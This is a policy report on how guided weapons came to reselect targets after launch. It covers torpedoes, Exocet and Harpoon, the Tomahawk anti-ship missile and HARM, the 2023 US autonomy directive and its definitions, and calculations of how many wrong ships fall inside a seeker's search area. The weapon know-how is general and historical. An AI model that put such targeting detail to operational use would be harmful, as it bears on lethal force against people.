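# Target reselection by guided weapons: how delegated discretion widened, and what it suggests about AI agent permissions

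## What a guided weapon decides after launch

A guided weapon can change course after launch. Most use this ability to reach a place or object that a person chose beforehand. For example, a bomb may steer by satellite signals to chosen coordinates, or a missile may follow the heat of one aircraft's engine. Some guided weapons also help find the target. The first weapon of this kind that the United States mass-produced was an air-dropped torpedo that detected submarines by their noise and turned towards it. It entered combat in May 1943, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), a short history and policy paper by a former US deputy secretary of defence.

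A weapon's engagement discretion is the set of choices about what to strike, and when, that it may make without a person's approval. "Choice" is a loose word here, because a processor compares sensor measurements with a stored pattern and starts the next step if they match. But the result matters as a choice would, because it determines which object the weapon hits.

Has that discretion widened since 1943, and if so, who decided that it should? Governments may have approved each extension knowing roughly where it led. Or there may have been drift, a widening in small steps whose sum nobody reviewed or approved. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts ask a related question about one family of weapons, whether its development since the 1980s has changed what people accept as human control over force. The answer for guided weapons might also bear on AI agents, programs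 that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a code repository, though that is not obvious in advance. Companies now let these agents take some actions without asking, and somebody has to decide how far that permission goes.

This report uses "delegated target reselection" to describe a weapon's discretion to switch targets after launch, whether its operator assigned the original target or the weapon found it. The term is not an official category. Governments and treaty drafters write about weapons that "select and engage" targets, but even that vocabulary is unsettled. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study in international law, finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves.

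### The steps of an attack

Militaries divide an attack into slightly different steps. NATO's are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A plainer set makes it easier to see who or what can do each one.

| Step | What a person can do | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spot something from a cockpit, a ship or a video feed | Report an object on radar, sonar or camera |
| Identify | Work out what the object is and whether the law permits an attack on it | Compare the object's signature with a stored library |
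| Select | Approve an attack on this object | Take the object that matches, or rank several that match |
| Release | Fire the weapon or switch it on | Fire in an automatic mode while an operator watches |
| Guide | Steer over a video link, or hold a laser on the target | Steer by the weapon's own sensor |
| Strike | Confirm the attack or call it off | Set off the warhead |
| Assess | Study images, or visit the site afterwards | Check whether the target is still there |

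A few machines do nearly everything in the right-hand column, in a narrow setting. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, has been in service since 1980. According to Sari, it searches, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement.

A planned strike starts well before detection, the first step in the table. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe a cycle of six phases, and the whole sequence from "find" to "assess" falls within the fifth. Before that phase, NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets. Analysts then study how an enemy system such as an air-defence network fits together, which can take months. Other staff check the intelligence, lawyers review each candidate, planners estimate the harm to civilians,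 and a commander signs off a ranked list. By Ekelhof's account, intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of all this work, and most target selection happens in offices before any weapon is launched.

That corrects the picture of a machine picking victims out of nothing, but it is more reassuring about some attacks than others. If planners have spent months on one particular radar station, the weapon that flies there has almost nothing left to select. If they approved "radars of this type, in this valley", they spent those months on the type, and nobody has looked at the individual radar that the weapon will hit or at what stands next to it. Sari makes much the same point in legal terms. Weapons that search for members of an approved category do only the last part of the selection, but in that part a positive match replaces the validation and approval that staff would otherwise give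 each target. Some attacks also skip most of the targeting cycle, because the target turned up late or the forces are defending themselves.

### Seekers, lock-on and waiting

A weapon's seeker is the sensor and processor that detect a target and steer the weapon towards it. In the 1943 torpedo the sensor was a set of underwater microphones around the body, while other weapons use a heat sensor, a radar or a camera. A weapon has "locked on" once its seeker has fixed on one source and is following it. It matters a good deal whether this happens before or after launch.

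With lock-on before launch, a pilot waits until the missile's seeker has locked on to the aircraft ahead and then fires, so the pilot and the seeker have the same object in view at release. With lock-on after launch, the seeker finds its target only once the weapon is in flight. For example, a crew might fire at a ship beyond the horizon, and the missile would fly most of the way by navigation alone before its radar switched on. In a passage that Sari quotes, the United States describes the operator in such a case as someone who anticipates that the weapon will find the intended target, which is a weaker assurance than seeing the target at launch.

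How much weaker depends on the acquisition basket, the area in which a seeker can find and lock on to something once it switches on. If the ship beyond the horizon steams at 20 knots and the radar comes on twenty minutes after the last sighting, the ship can be anywhere within about seven nautical miles of where the crew last saw it, a circle of roughly 140 square nautical miles. Doubling the delay makes the circle four times as large. A basket that covers the whole circle will very probably contain the intended ship, but it may also contain a tanker.

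If only one ship is there, the seeker finds the one the operator expected, but if there are three, the weapon selects which one to hit. Sari notes that once the settings at release let a seeker home in on any target of a given class within a search area, the weapon becomes hard to distinguish from one that selects its own targets. So whether the same missile carries out its operator's choice or replaces it can depend on which other ships are nearby.

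A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can wait over an area before it attacks, which gives it more time to search for a target. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons built to destroy the radar-guided missile sites that threaten aircraft. HARM, an American homing missile, has a range of about 55 miles and about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. A crew normally fires HARM at a known radar, but Harpy's longer search time lets its crew launch it without knowing whether there is a radar in the area. Harpy compares any emissions it picks up with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation.

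Brookings compares such a weapon to an airborne mine that can wait only as long as its fuel lasts. The comparison fits Harpy better than it fits loitering munitions in general. Switchblade, a small American loitering munition that stays up for about fifteen minutes, sends video back to a soldier who can guide the attack. A weapon may therefore be able to wait for a target but have very little ability to choose one.

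### What can limit the discretion

People who delegate discretion can also set limits on it, called bounds. Six bounds recur in the literature.

- Area: the weapon may attack only inside a defined zone. This need not equal its range, since its operators can set the seeker to work over only part of the flight.
- Time: the search ends after a set period, and the weapon then shuts down, destroys itself or runs out of fuel.
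- Target class: the weapon may attack only one general kind of object, such as air-defence radars, and ignores whatever its library does not contain.
- Number of attacks: a missile can make one. A system with many rounds can repeat a mistake. If each attack carried an independent 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong thing, ten attacks would carry about an 18 percent chance of at least one such error.
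- Ability to recall: a person can stop the weapon after launch, or send it to do something else.
- Duty to ask: in some circumstances the weapon must get an answer from a person before it goes on. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, as Work quotes it, requires a weapon that cannot finish in the time its commander intended either to break off or to seek further input from an operator.

Most of these appear in *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the GGE on LAWS, a UN group of government experts. It would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, and ensure people can deactivate a weapon in good time. To protect these bounds, it adds a rule missing from the six, that the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human. None of this is binding yet. In September 2026, 128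 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But the review conference in November produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty, because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Only some of the bounds depend on communication. An operator can set area, time, target class and number of attacks before launch, and these limits hold even if the weapon receives no further signals. Recall and the duty to ask need a working radio link. Work points out that a link costs money and gives an enemy something to attack, and Brookings observes that these weapons are most useful where jamming makes communication unreliable. A force that relies on recall as its main safeguard may therefore lose it when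 the fighting is worst.

Bounds also make it harder to measure whether discretion has grown. An engineer can widen a weapon's discretion by writing new software, but a commander can widen it just as much without modifying the weapon, by doubling the search time, drawing a larger box on the map or sending the weapon to a busier stretch of sea.

### Approving a description

Ordering the launch of a searching weapon delegates part of the targeting decision to the weapon. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". With a shell or an ordinary bomb, somebody has judged that the target, which can be any sort of thing, is at a particular place at a particular moment. With other weapons, a person approves a description of the target, and the place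 and moment depend on what the sensor detects. A companion paper, *Targeting people* (2019), describes the human decision to attack as passing through sensors, algorithms and profiles that somebody encoded in advance.

The description can include only things that the sensor can measure, so it may also fit things the designers did not intend to attack. Article 36 uses the term "target profile" for the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force, and the landmine is its simplest example. Designers intend an anti-personnel mine for enemy soldiers, but its trigger may be a spring that gives way under more than 10 kilograms, so a farmer or a goat can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms, which rules out most people on foot but does not distinguish an army truck from a school bus.

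More elaborate sensors narrow the gap but don't close it. If a commander uses a weapon that responds to engine heat to destroy armoured vehicles on a road that civilians also use, it may respond to their cars and lorries too. Article 36 also warns against testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, because those tests don't show what else would set it off. Machine learning makes this worse because people may be unable to say which features trigger recognition, and the objects that fool the software need not look anything like the target to a person.

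A narrower profile lets a real target escape if its signature is slightly off that day. Some profiles do fit closely, such as one built on the sound of an individual ship. The setting can also make up for a crude profile. Work judges that the risk of mistakes from a 1979 American anti-submarine mine was extremely low, partly because there was nothing civilian at those depths.

People disagree about whether approving a description is enough. Work thinks it is, so long as the weapon's actions follow directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. His example is an American bomb that releases forty small submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition finds its own vehicle within seconds, so requiring a person to approve every hit would take forty operators. The example is persuasive for an attack that lasts seconds against a formation somebody has just picked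 out, but much less so for a weapon two hours into a search.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), stresses that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. Sari argues that the law requires attackers to verify the actual object of an attack, not just its category, so a launch order cannot fully discharge that duty. The United States has told the UN that the important issue is whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, however simple or sophisticated its reasoning.

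The law requires that an attacker be able to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective", but lawyers have not settled how specific that has to be, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2023). Some read the phrase to include a class of targets. If they are right, whoever approved the class has already made the choice the law requires; otherwise, part of that choice is still open when the weapon is in the air.

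## Target reselection and its hard cases

A target can drive off, stop transmitting or blow up while a weapon is still on its way. The weapon's response depends on what its designers built in and what its operators switched on. People use the unhelpfully broad term "retargeting" for at least four arrangements that differ in who selected the target.

### Four arrangements

Reacquisition means finding the same target again after losing it. For example, a missile's seeker might lose a car under a bridge and pick it up again on the far side. A person had already selected the car, so the weapon has not selected a new target. In a related case, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 loitering munition could keep pursuing a selected target after the radio link to the operator failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

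But something has to establish that the car on the far side of the bridge is the same car. If the seeker holds only a general pattern, it will accept any similar car in roughly the right place, and the weapon will not detect the switch. Mark Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons, suggests that states could require an accountable operator to act whenever sensor data might represent either the old target or a new one. He also suggests that the weapon system keep an encrypted record of each such decision.

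Switching within an approved group is a looser arrangement. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a pilot who fires several missiles at a group of oncoming aircraft. If one aircraft goes down early and the missile aimed at it turns towards the next, the pilot has already approved that target too. Work's bomb with forty submunitions operates on the same principle. In both cases a person selects the group and the weapons divide it up, so the weapons have little discretion as long as the group is small and stays together.

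In a class search, a person selects a type of object and an area, and the weapon selects the individual object, even if nobody knew it was there. Harpy does this with radars. Strictly speaking, choosing the first radar is a selection, and only switching to another would be a reselection. In practice the same permission covers both, because the operator has approved any radar in the area.

The last arrangement is redirection, in which a new target arrives over a link from outside. The Block IV version of Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, has such a link. If an officer sends the missile a new target, a person has still selected it, but later than usual and perhaps with better information. The sender might also be another weapon, or software that matches targets to available weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends software that would let an Army reconnaissance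 platform cue a Navy loitering munition that is closer to the target. It predicts that such software will soon select targets without an operator, and argues that the software should then count as an autonomous weapon system itself. The munition in such a network might have no discretion, since it flies to the target it receives, so an inspector who examined only the munition would miss that the target might not have been selected by a person.

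### The 2023 definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that replaced a 2012 version, provides official American terms for some of these distinctions. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be a discrete set of objects, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Neither a general class nor a particular model of tank qualifies. The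 directive defines target selection as "identification" of a target or group for engagement. The 2012 version, as Gubrud quotes it, used "determination" instead.

Most of the four arrangements fit these terms well enough. Reacquisition and switching within a group are semi-autonomous, because the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to track targets, prioritize selected ones and home in on them. A class search is autonomous. Redirection by an officer is semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected the target. Redirection by software is harder to place. The definitions apply to a "weapon system", and CSIS complains that people still take this to mean the drone or munition and overlook the program that commands it.

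The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do but semi-autonomous weapons by what somebody intends them to do, so a single weapon could satisfy both definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the categories rest mainly on the operator's role and much less on technical sophistication. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. An Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. On that account, the Altius is a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one.

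The label affects whether a weapon needs senior review, which means approval by top defence officials before development and again before fielding. Autonomous weapons need this review, with some exceptions, mostly for defensive systems, while semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode do not. The label does not settle whether the United States may build or use the weapon, and Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop.

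### When the category depends on the launch

The definitions are harder to apply to lock-on after launch. Scharre and Horowitz explain that an air-to-air missile in this mode carries no data on the particular aircraft the pilot wants to hit, and its seeker searches for something that fits its parameters. Taken by itself, that is a class search in a small volume of sky. The pilot turns it into an attack on a particular aircraft by firing at a time and in a direction that leave only the intended aircraft in the seeker's view.

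The directive is consistent with this reasoning. It classes homing munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures "to maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones that an operator selected. The category therefore depends on how people use the weapon as well as on its design. A missile fired at a lone bomber on a fresh radar track is semi-autonomous, but the same missile arguably is not if a pilot fires it into a crowded sky based on an old report.

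The clause is also loose. It calls for maximising a probability but sets no minimum, so the best available tactics can satisfy it even when the odds are poor. It also covers only the moment when the seeker activates. That is enough for a missile with seconds left to fly, but during a longer search other objects can enter the basket.

Even the word "targets" is ambiguous. If it means military targets, the clause rules out a second enemy frigate in the basket but not a merchant ship. The drafters can hardly have wanted that, since the directive's stated purpose includes minimising unintended engagements, but the wording permits it.

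The Pentagon foresaw that a weapon might change category in use. The directive makes combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge of US operations, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval. The clause sets no threshold, so it is hard to see how a commander would know when the use of a homing missile no longer fit those terms.

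### Hard cases

Suppose an operator selects one tank, and it is already burning when the weapon arrives. A crude seeker that cannot tell a wreck from a working tank will hit the wreck, so the question of whether to attack another target arises only with better seekers. The directive requires a weapon to break off or request operator input when it cannot do what its operator intended, so a weapon sent against that one tank should not move on to the tank beside it. But if the operator had selected the whole formation, the neighbouring tank would be an approved target and the weapon could attack it.

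Two identical weapons could thus make the same turn in the air, and only one would have broken the rule. The rule also creates an incentive to select targets more broadly. A weapon without a working link cannot consult an operator, so it can only break off, and its owners lose an expensive munition. They can avoid that loss next time by selecting a formation instead of a single tank. That choice is legitimate under the definitions, and it gives the weapon more discretion.

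Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Just Security finds the directive unclear on how tightly bound a group must be, and says that letting the drones hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. If the drones then broke the laws of war, it is also uncertain whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would be responsible.

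A practical problem supports that doubt. The tanks formed a discrete group because they were together at a particular place and time. Once they have scattered, only a continuous track of each tank from the original sighting can show that it was a member. Without that track, a drone's sensor can show only that an object is a tank of the right type in roughly the right area. The swarm is then doing a class search, which the directive treats as autonomous, even though the order was to attack a particular formation. The problem is worse for a convoy on a public road, because other vehicles may be mixed in with it.

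Radars raise a different difficulty because a seeker can lose them even when they haven't moved. A crew fires a homing missile at a radar they have good reason to think is hostile. The radar switches off, and another of the same type switches on a few kilometres away, inside the basket. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that nobody supervises such a missile after launch, and that the radar it finds might be on the roof of a school or hospital. The speaker classes these missiles as semi-autonomous.

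Perhaps nobody would record the switch from one radar to the other as a mistake. The directive calls an engagement unintended if it hits a person or object that commanders or operators did not mean US operations to target, or if it causes unacceptable collateral damage. Commanders may well have meant to destroy a second radar in the same air-defence network sooner or later. On a natural reading, then, the missile could hit an object that no operator had selected for it and the engagement would not count as unintended, unless it caused unacceptable collateral damage.

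A merchant ship is a clearer case because nobody intended to hit it. The chance that one is in the area the weapon searches depends mostly on how old the targeting information is and how much shipping traffic there is.

### How many other ships are in the basket

A warship moving at 15 knots (27.8 kilometres an hour) can travel 13.9 kilometres in 30 minutes. If a crew last saw it 30 minutes ago, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 606 square kilometres around that position. If the basket covers the circle and these waters hold one other ship per 200 square kilometres, the basket contains about three ships that the crew did not select. The circle's area grows with the square of the delay, so if the last sighting is only five minutes old, the circle shrinks to about 17 square kilometres and the expected number of other ships falls to 0.08.

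If the other ships are scattered at random and the basket contains an average of three of them after half an hour, the chance that it contains none is about 5 percent, compared with about 92 percent after five minutes. A seeker that accepted any ship and chose one at random would hit the intended one a little under a third of the time after half an hour.

Most seekers are more discriminating than that. A seeker's false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong objects it would treat as matches. Multiplying that rate by the number of other ships gives the number of wrong ships the missile might attack.

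| Age of last sighting | Possible area (sq km) | Other ships expected | Wrong matches expected at a 1-in-10 rate | Wrong matches expected at a 1-in-50 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 15 minutes | 152 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 30 minutes | 606 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Good recognition can therefore make up for old information. A seeker that wrongly accepts one ship in 36 is as safe with a half-hour-old sighting as an undiscriminating seeker is with a five-minute-old one. (These are numbers of wrong ships available to hit. The missile might still reach the right one first.)

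If the warship is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, shrinking the basket leaves fewer wrong ships to hit but does not make a ship that the seeker finds any more likely to be the right one. A basket a quarter of the size would contain 0.76 other ships on average, but it would have only one chance in four of containing the warship. To improve the odds, the crew would need fresher information, water with fewer other ships or a better seeker. Knowing the warship's course would also help, because the crew could then rule out most of the circle.

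The example simplifies conditions at sea. Merchant ships keep to lanes and gather near ports, so an average density can be badly wrong for the area the missile searches. The seeker's false-acceptance rate also varies with conditions. Gubrud describes an anti-ship missile whose computers must tell an enemy cruiser from a cruise liner. They compare signals with a database and produce a score, but the signals vary with the angle of view, the weather and enemy countermeasures. The designers can set a high threshold for attack, but they cannot demand complete certainty, because then the missile would never hit anything. Tests on warships alone would not show how often the seeker accepts a liner, a problem Article 36 warned about with tests on armoured vehicles.

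### Is "semi-autonomous" the right word?

Scharre and Horowitz would call an attack on a chosen warship "human-targeted". They give the example of German submarine crews in the Second World War, who fired acoustic homing torpedoes only after finding a ship, since a torpedo fired into the open ocean would have been wasted. They argue that later homing missiles are much the same, because their short flight and narrow field of view make them useless without a specific target, whereas a loitering munition can search for one even if its sensor and algorithm are no more sophisticated.

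For them, the decision that matters is the one a person makes at launch, and they prefer not to call anything the weapon does a "decision". They add that if homing amounted to selecting, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly 75 years and the whole debate would be needless.

Scharre and Horowitz are excellent guides to what the American definitions mean. Scharre was a principal author of the 2012 directive, as Gubrud notes. Horowitz directed the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision, which he described to reporters as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Because of these roles, the agreement between their paper and the directive is not independent support for either. They also assume at the outset that autonomous weapons, however one defines them, generally do not exist yet, and infer that a definition that covers large numbers of existing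 weapons is almost certainly wrong. A reader who doubts the assumption has less reason to accept the definition.

Gubrud does doubt it. He proposes "autonomy without mystery", under which any system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. If it also does what its user intended, "it just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". By that standard many missiles already in service are autonomous, including those that lock on after launch. He thinks the directive's description of how these missiles work implies that they are autonomous, but that the directive exempts them from senior review by calling them semi-autonomous.

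Gubrud is concerned about the next generation of weapons, such as the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon then entering production. He says it can search for an enemy fleet, identify its target among nearby ships and plan its approach, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud objects that if a weapon counts as semi-autonomous whenever a person names its target, even the robot assassin in *The Terminator* might qualify. He expects the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to break down as machines make increasingly complicated decisions that people describe as carrying out human intentions.

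The drawback of Gubrud's definition is that it puts an old torpedo and a swarm hunting for tanks in the same category. His remedy is to list the accepted classes of weapon and exempt them, some with restrictions. The advantage is that somebody would have to defend each exemption, while a broad "semi-autonomous" category would cover future weapons without further argument. But drawing up the list would be slow, and governments would haggle over every entry.

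CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* takes another approach, putting traditional homing munitions in a separate class of "automatic" weapons, which perform fixed functions against selected categories of targets and so behave predictably. But in the shipping example, even a perfectly predictable seeker hits a different ship depending on which ones are in the basket, so a crew that knows exactly how the missile works still needs to know which ships are in the area.

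Neither side's definition distinguishes attacks that rely on the crew's knowledge from attacks that rely on recognition software. With a five-minute-old sighting and a seeker that accepts anything, the crew's knowledge keeps wrong ships out of the attack, and the expected number is 0.08. With a half-hour-old sighting and a 1-in-50 seeker, recognition software keeps most of them out, and the expected number is 0.06. Scharre and Horowitz would presumably call both attacks semi-autonomous, because a person chose the warship. Gubrud would call both autonomous, because nobody intervenes after launch. But the first fails when the crew's report is wrong, and the second when the software misidentifies a ship that its designers had not allowed for. A navy could shift from relying on its crews to relying on the software, a few minutes of delay at a time, without its missiles changing category under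 either definition.

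## Homing torpedoes and missiles: discretion granted and withdrawn

The first homing weapons depended almost entirely on what their crews knew, because their seekers could recognise very little. Over the following decades, designers increased the weapons' range much faster than their ability to recognise targets. This was tolerable as long as nearly everything around the target belonged to the enemy. When it didn't, armed forces several times withdrew the weapon's discretion, either by giving up the weapon or by putting an operator back in control of it.

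### Torpedoes that steered towards noise

German submarines began using the Zaunkönig, or Wren, torpedo in 1943, mainly against the warships that escorted convoys. As Scharre and Horowitz describe it, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two hydrophones, which steered it towards propeller noise. The crew chose when and in which direction to fire. After that, the torpedo steered towards whichever propeller its hydrophones picked up best, and it could not tell a destroyer from a freighter, or a British ship from a German one.

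The straight run was the main limit on the Wren's homing, because it kept the seeker off until the torpedo was clear of the submarine that fired it. Crews also had orders to dive and go quiet after firing, in case the torpedo turned back. The Allies soon began towing noisemakers behind their escorts, and the Wren often homed in on the noisemaker instead of the ship.

Almost every propeller near a convoy belonged to an Allied ship, so a captain who fired at an escort and hit a freighter had usually still hit an enemy. The crude seeker wasted torpedoes and endangered the submarine, but it seldom led to an attack on a ship the German navy did not want to attack.

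Fido, the American torpedo of the same year, also homed on noise. Where it could hunt was limited by where an aircraft dropped it, usually a patch of sea where a submarine had just dived. Aircrews had previously relied on depth charges, which did nothing if the submarine had moved far enough away, but Fido could follow it. Scharre and Horowitz treat the Wren's homing as a correction for poor aim, which seems a fair description for torpedoes with such a short reach.

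In 1945 the US Navy used the Bat, which Work identifies as the first autonomous radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb to see combat. A ship reflects radar even with its engines stopped, but the echo gives little more than the ship's position and rough size.

### Radar seekers and the loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

The French Exocet and American Harpoon missiles brought radar homing to most Western navies in the 1970s. Harpoon went to sea on ships in 1977, followed by versions for aircraft in 1979 and submarines in 1981, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog. Both missiles can lock on after launch, in which case the crew sets the target's expected position and the seeker selects an echo near it. The short flight and small search area limit that choice. The main difference from the torpedoes was distance, since a crew could now attack a ship it never saw.

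On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, two Argentine jets flew towards the British fleet in search of an aircraft carrier. They fired two Exocets at a radar echo and turned for home. The frigate Ambuscade fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that produce false echoes. According to the usual reconstruction, the chaff drew the missiles away from the warships, and once past it their seekers found the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that Britain had requisitioned to carry helicopters and stores. The ship had no chaff. Twelve men died, and it sank three days later. The fire destroyed three large transport helicopters, which is one reason British troops crossed the islands on foot.

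Accounts differ on how many missiles hit and which echo the pilots had picked, but the pilots did not intend to attack a container ship. They selected an echo they believed was a carrier, without ever identifying it. If the usual reconstruction is right, the missiles lost that echo and locked onto another. They stayed within their limits, since they were still in their search area, near the end of a short flight, and attacking a ship. The pilots had no link to call them off.

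In this case the enemy caused the reselection. Ambuscade's defence worked, but the missile then selected a ship that had none. Designers can only partly prevent this, because an enemy has good reason to make a seeker lose the right target, and a seeker that gives up at the first false echo is useless in a weapon.

The switch did not hurt Argentina. The Atlantic Conveyor was carrying military equipment, so it was a lawful target, and it turned out to be a valuable one. But the seeker did not measure the ship's cargo, legal status or value. A British hospital ship, the Uganda, was also in the region, and its main protection against a stray Exocet was an agreed neutral zone north of the islands, well away from the fleet.

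Six years later, in December 1988, a Harpoon with a dummy warhead accidentally struck the Indian freighter Jagvivek during a US Navy exercise off Hawaii, killing a man on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports that the Navy blamed the freighter for entering restricted waters and diverting the missile from its intended target. The captain replied that he was following a course the Navy had given him and had been told 40 minutes before the impact that he was out of the danger area. Whoever was right, the safeguard depended on people keeping other ships out of the area.

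The US Navy did not fire any Harpoon missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Cruise Missiles* (1995), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Navy officials said that radar seekers of this kind could not pick out the intended ship from several echoes, which made the missiles of limited use where neutral ships sailed among enemy ones. The missile and its official category had not changed, so a count of weapons in service would not show that commanders had chosen not to use it.

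### The Tomahawk that searched for its ship

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) used a seeker derived from Harpoon's but flew about four times as far. GAO's 1981 report *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* gives ranges of about 60 nautical miles for Harpoon and 250 for TASM. At roughly three-quarters of the speed of sound, TASM needed half an hour to fly that far. A warship making 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles during the flight, and could be 45 from its reported position if the report was already an hour old at launch.

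The Navy solved this by letting the missile search. A crew fixed a bearing and an estimated range. Work explains that if TASM detected nothing at the end of its flight, it began a radar search pattern over the area the target could have reached since launch. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* adds that allowing for this pattern cut the useful range from about 450 nautical miles to 250. It also describes a receiver that checked for the intended ship's type of radar, which could help only if that ship was transmitting.

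Harpoon crews had delegated the choice of a radar echo near the target's predicted position, while TASM crews delegated the search for a ship that might be far from it. The search area still limited where the missile could look, but its size now depended on how old the crew's information was.

GAO objected to TASM in a 1981 report, before the Navy committed itself to production. It found that nobody had officially approved the mission need and that the threat the missile was meant to counter was relatively low. The Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978 had found its ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon seriously limited, with ship identification especially weak. GAO also complained that the continuing tests had no specific criteria for success and took place in a structured environment. The missile nevertheless reached surface ships in 1982 and submarines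 in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

In a 1980s simulation of wartime use, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships, according to the blog Naval Gazing. That leaves 61 that hit nothing. The blog credits a history by Norman Friedman for most of its account of the targeting system but does not tie these figures to a particular study, so they are best treated as rough.

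How good that result is depends on what people thought they were delegating. Of the missiles that hit a ship, 90 percent hit an enemy ship, which sounds respectable for a class search, but only 22 percent hit the ship the crew had selected. About half as many hit a neutral ship. The Navy's goal was for 90 percent of missiles to hit the original target. Relaxing that goal to "any enemy ship" would have widened the missile's discretion considerably without any change to the missile itself.

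Instead the Navy gave up TASM, removing it from warships in 1994, according to CSIS. Navy officials told GAO that they had reduced its role because it was poorly suited to coastal waters crowded with combatants and non-combatants. They had meant it for use in the open ocean against ships in a battle group. The U.S. Naval Institute gives a slightly different reason, which is that the fleet could not at the time identify and target ships several hundred miles away.

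Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, finds both arguments ill-conceived. He writes that the Navy could still target TASM at ranges beyond Harpoon's reach, and that a war with the Soviet Union might have taken the fleet into the crowded Mediterranean and Baltic anyway. He blames the Navy's neglect of long-range missiles on its attachment to aircraft carriers, and notes that the Navy had built only about 600 TASMs by 1995, roughly a tenth of the Harpoon inventory.

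Filipoff has a point about timing. The identification problem was documented in 1981, so its discovery cannot explain a withdrawal in 1994. By then, the Navy expected to fight in different waters. It no longer faced large Soviet formations in mid-ocean, and it could use more land-attack missiles, which it planned to make by rebuilding the TASMs. None of these accounts mentions anyone deciding that a missile should not choose its own ship. The Navy judged that the TASM would choose badly in the waters where it would now be used, and that judgement would no longer apply if a better seeker became available.

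According to GAO, the Navy was considering two solutions to this problem for the proposed successor. One was an imaging seeker that would attack only a ship matching a stored picture, and the other was data links through which people could abort the missile or redirect it if its first target had already been destroyed. The Block IV, which entered the fleet in 2004, was a land-attack missile, but it did include the redirection link. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page from the Navy's aviation command, says that people can use the link to send the missile to any of 15 stored alternatives or to new coordinates. A person therefore chose any new target, whereas TASM's software had chosen another ship when the first was missing.

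### Missiles that home on radars

Anti-radiation missiles attack air-defence radars by following their transmissions. The United States used the Shrike missile in Vietnam and introduced its successor, HARM, in the 1980s. Ground crews had to fit each Shrike with a seeker for a particular frequency band before take-off. HARM covers a much wider range of frequencies, so the change removed a limit on which types of radar a missile could attack, one that had existed only because of the older technology.

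HARM has three basic modes. In the first, the missile's seeker detects a radar while the missile is still on the aircraft, and the crew decides whether to fire at it. In the second, the aircraft's warning equipment detects a threatening radar and passes the details to the missile. In the third, the crew fires towards a place where planners expect a radar, which may not yet be transmitting, and the seeker has to find it after launch. This mode's success depends on what planners knew beforehand. The missile's search is limited to the direction of fire, a flight of a few minutes and the types of radar the crew has specified.

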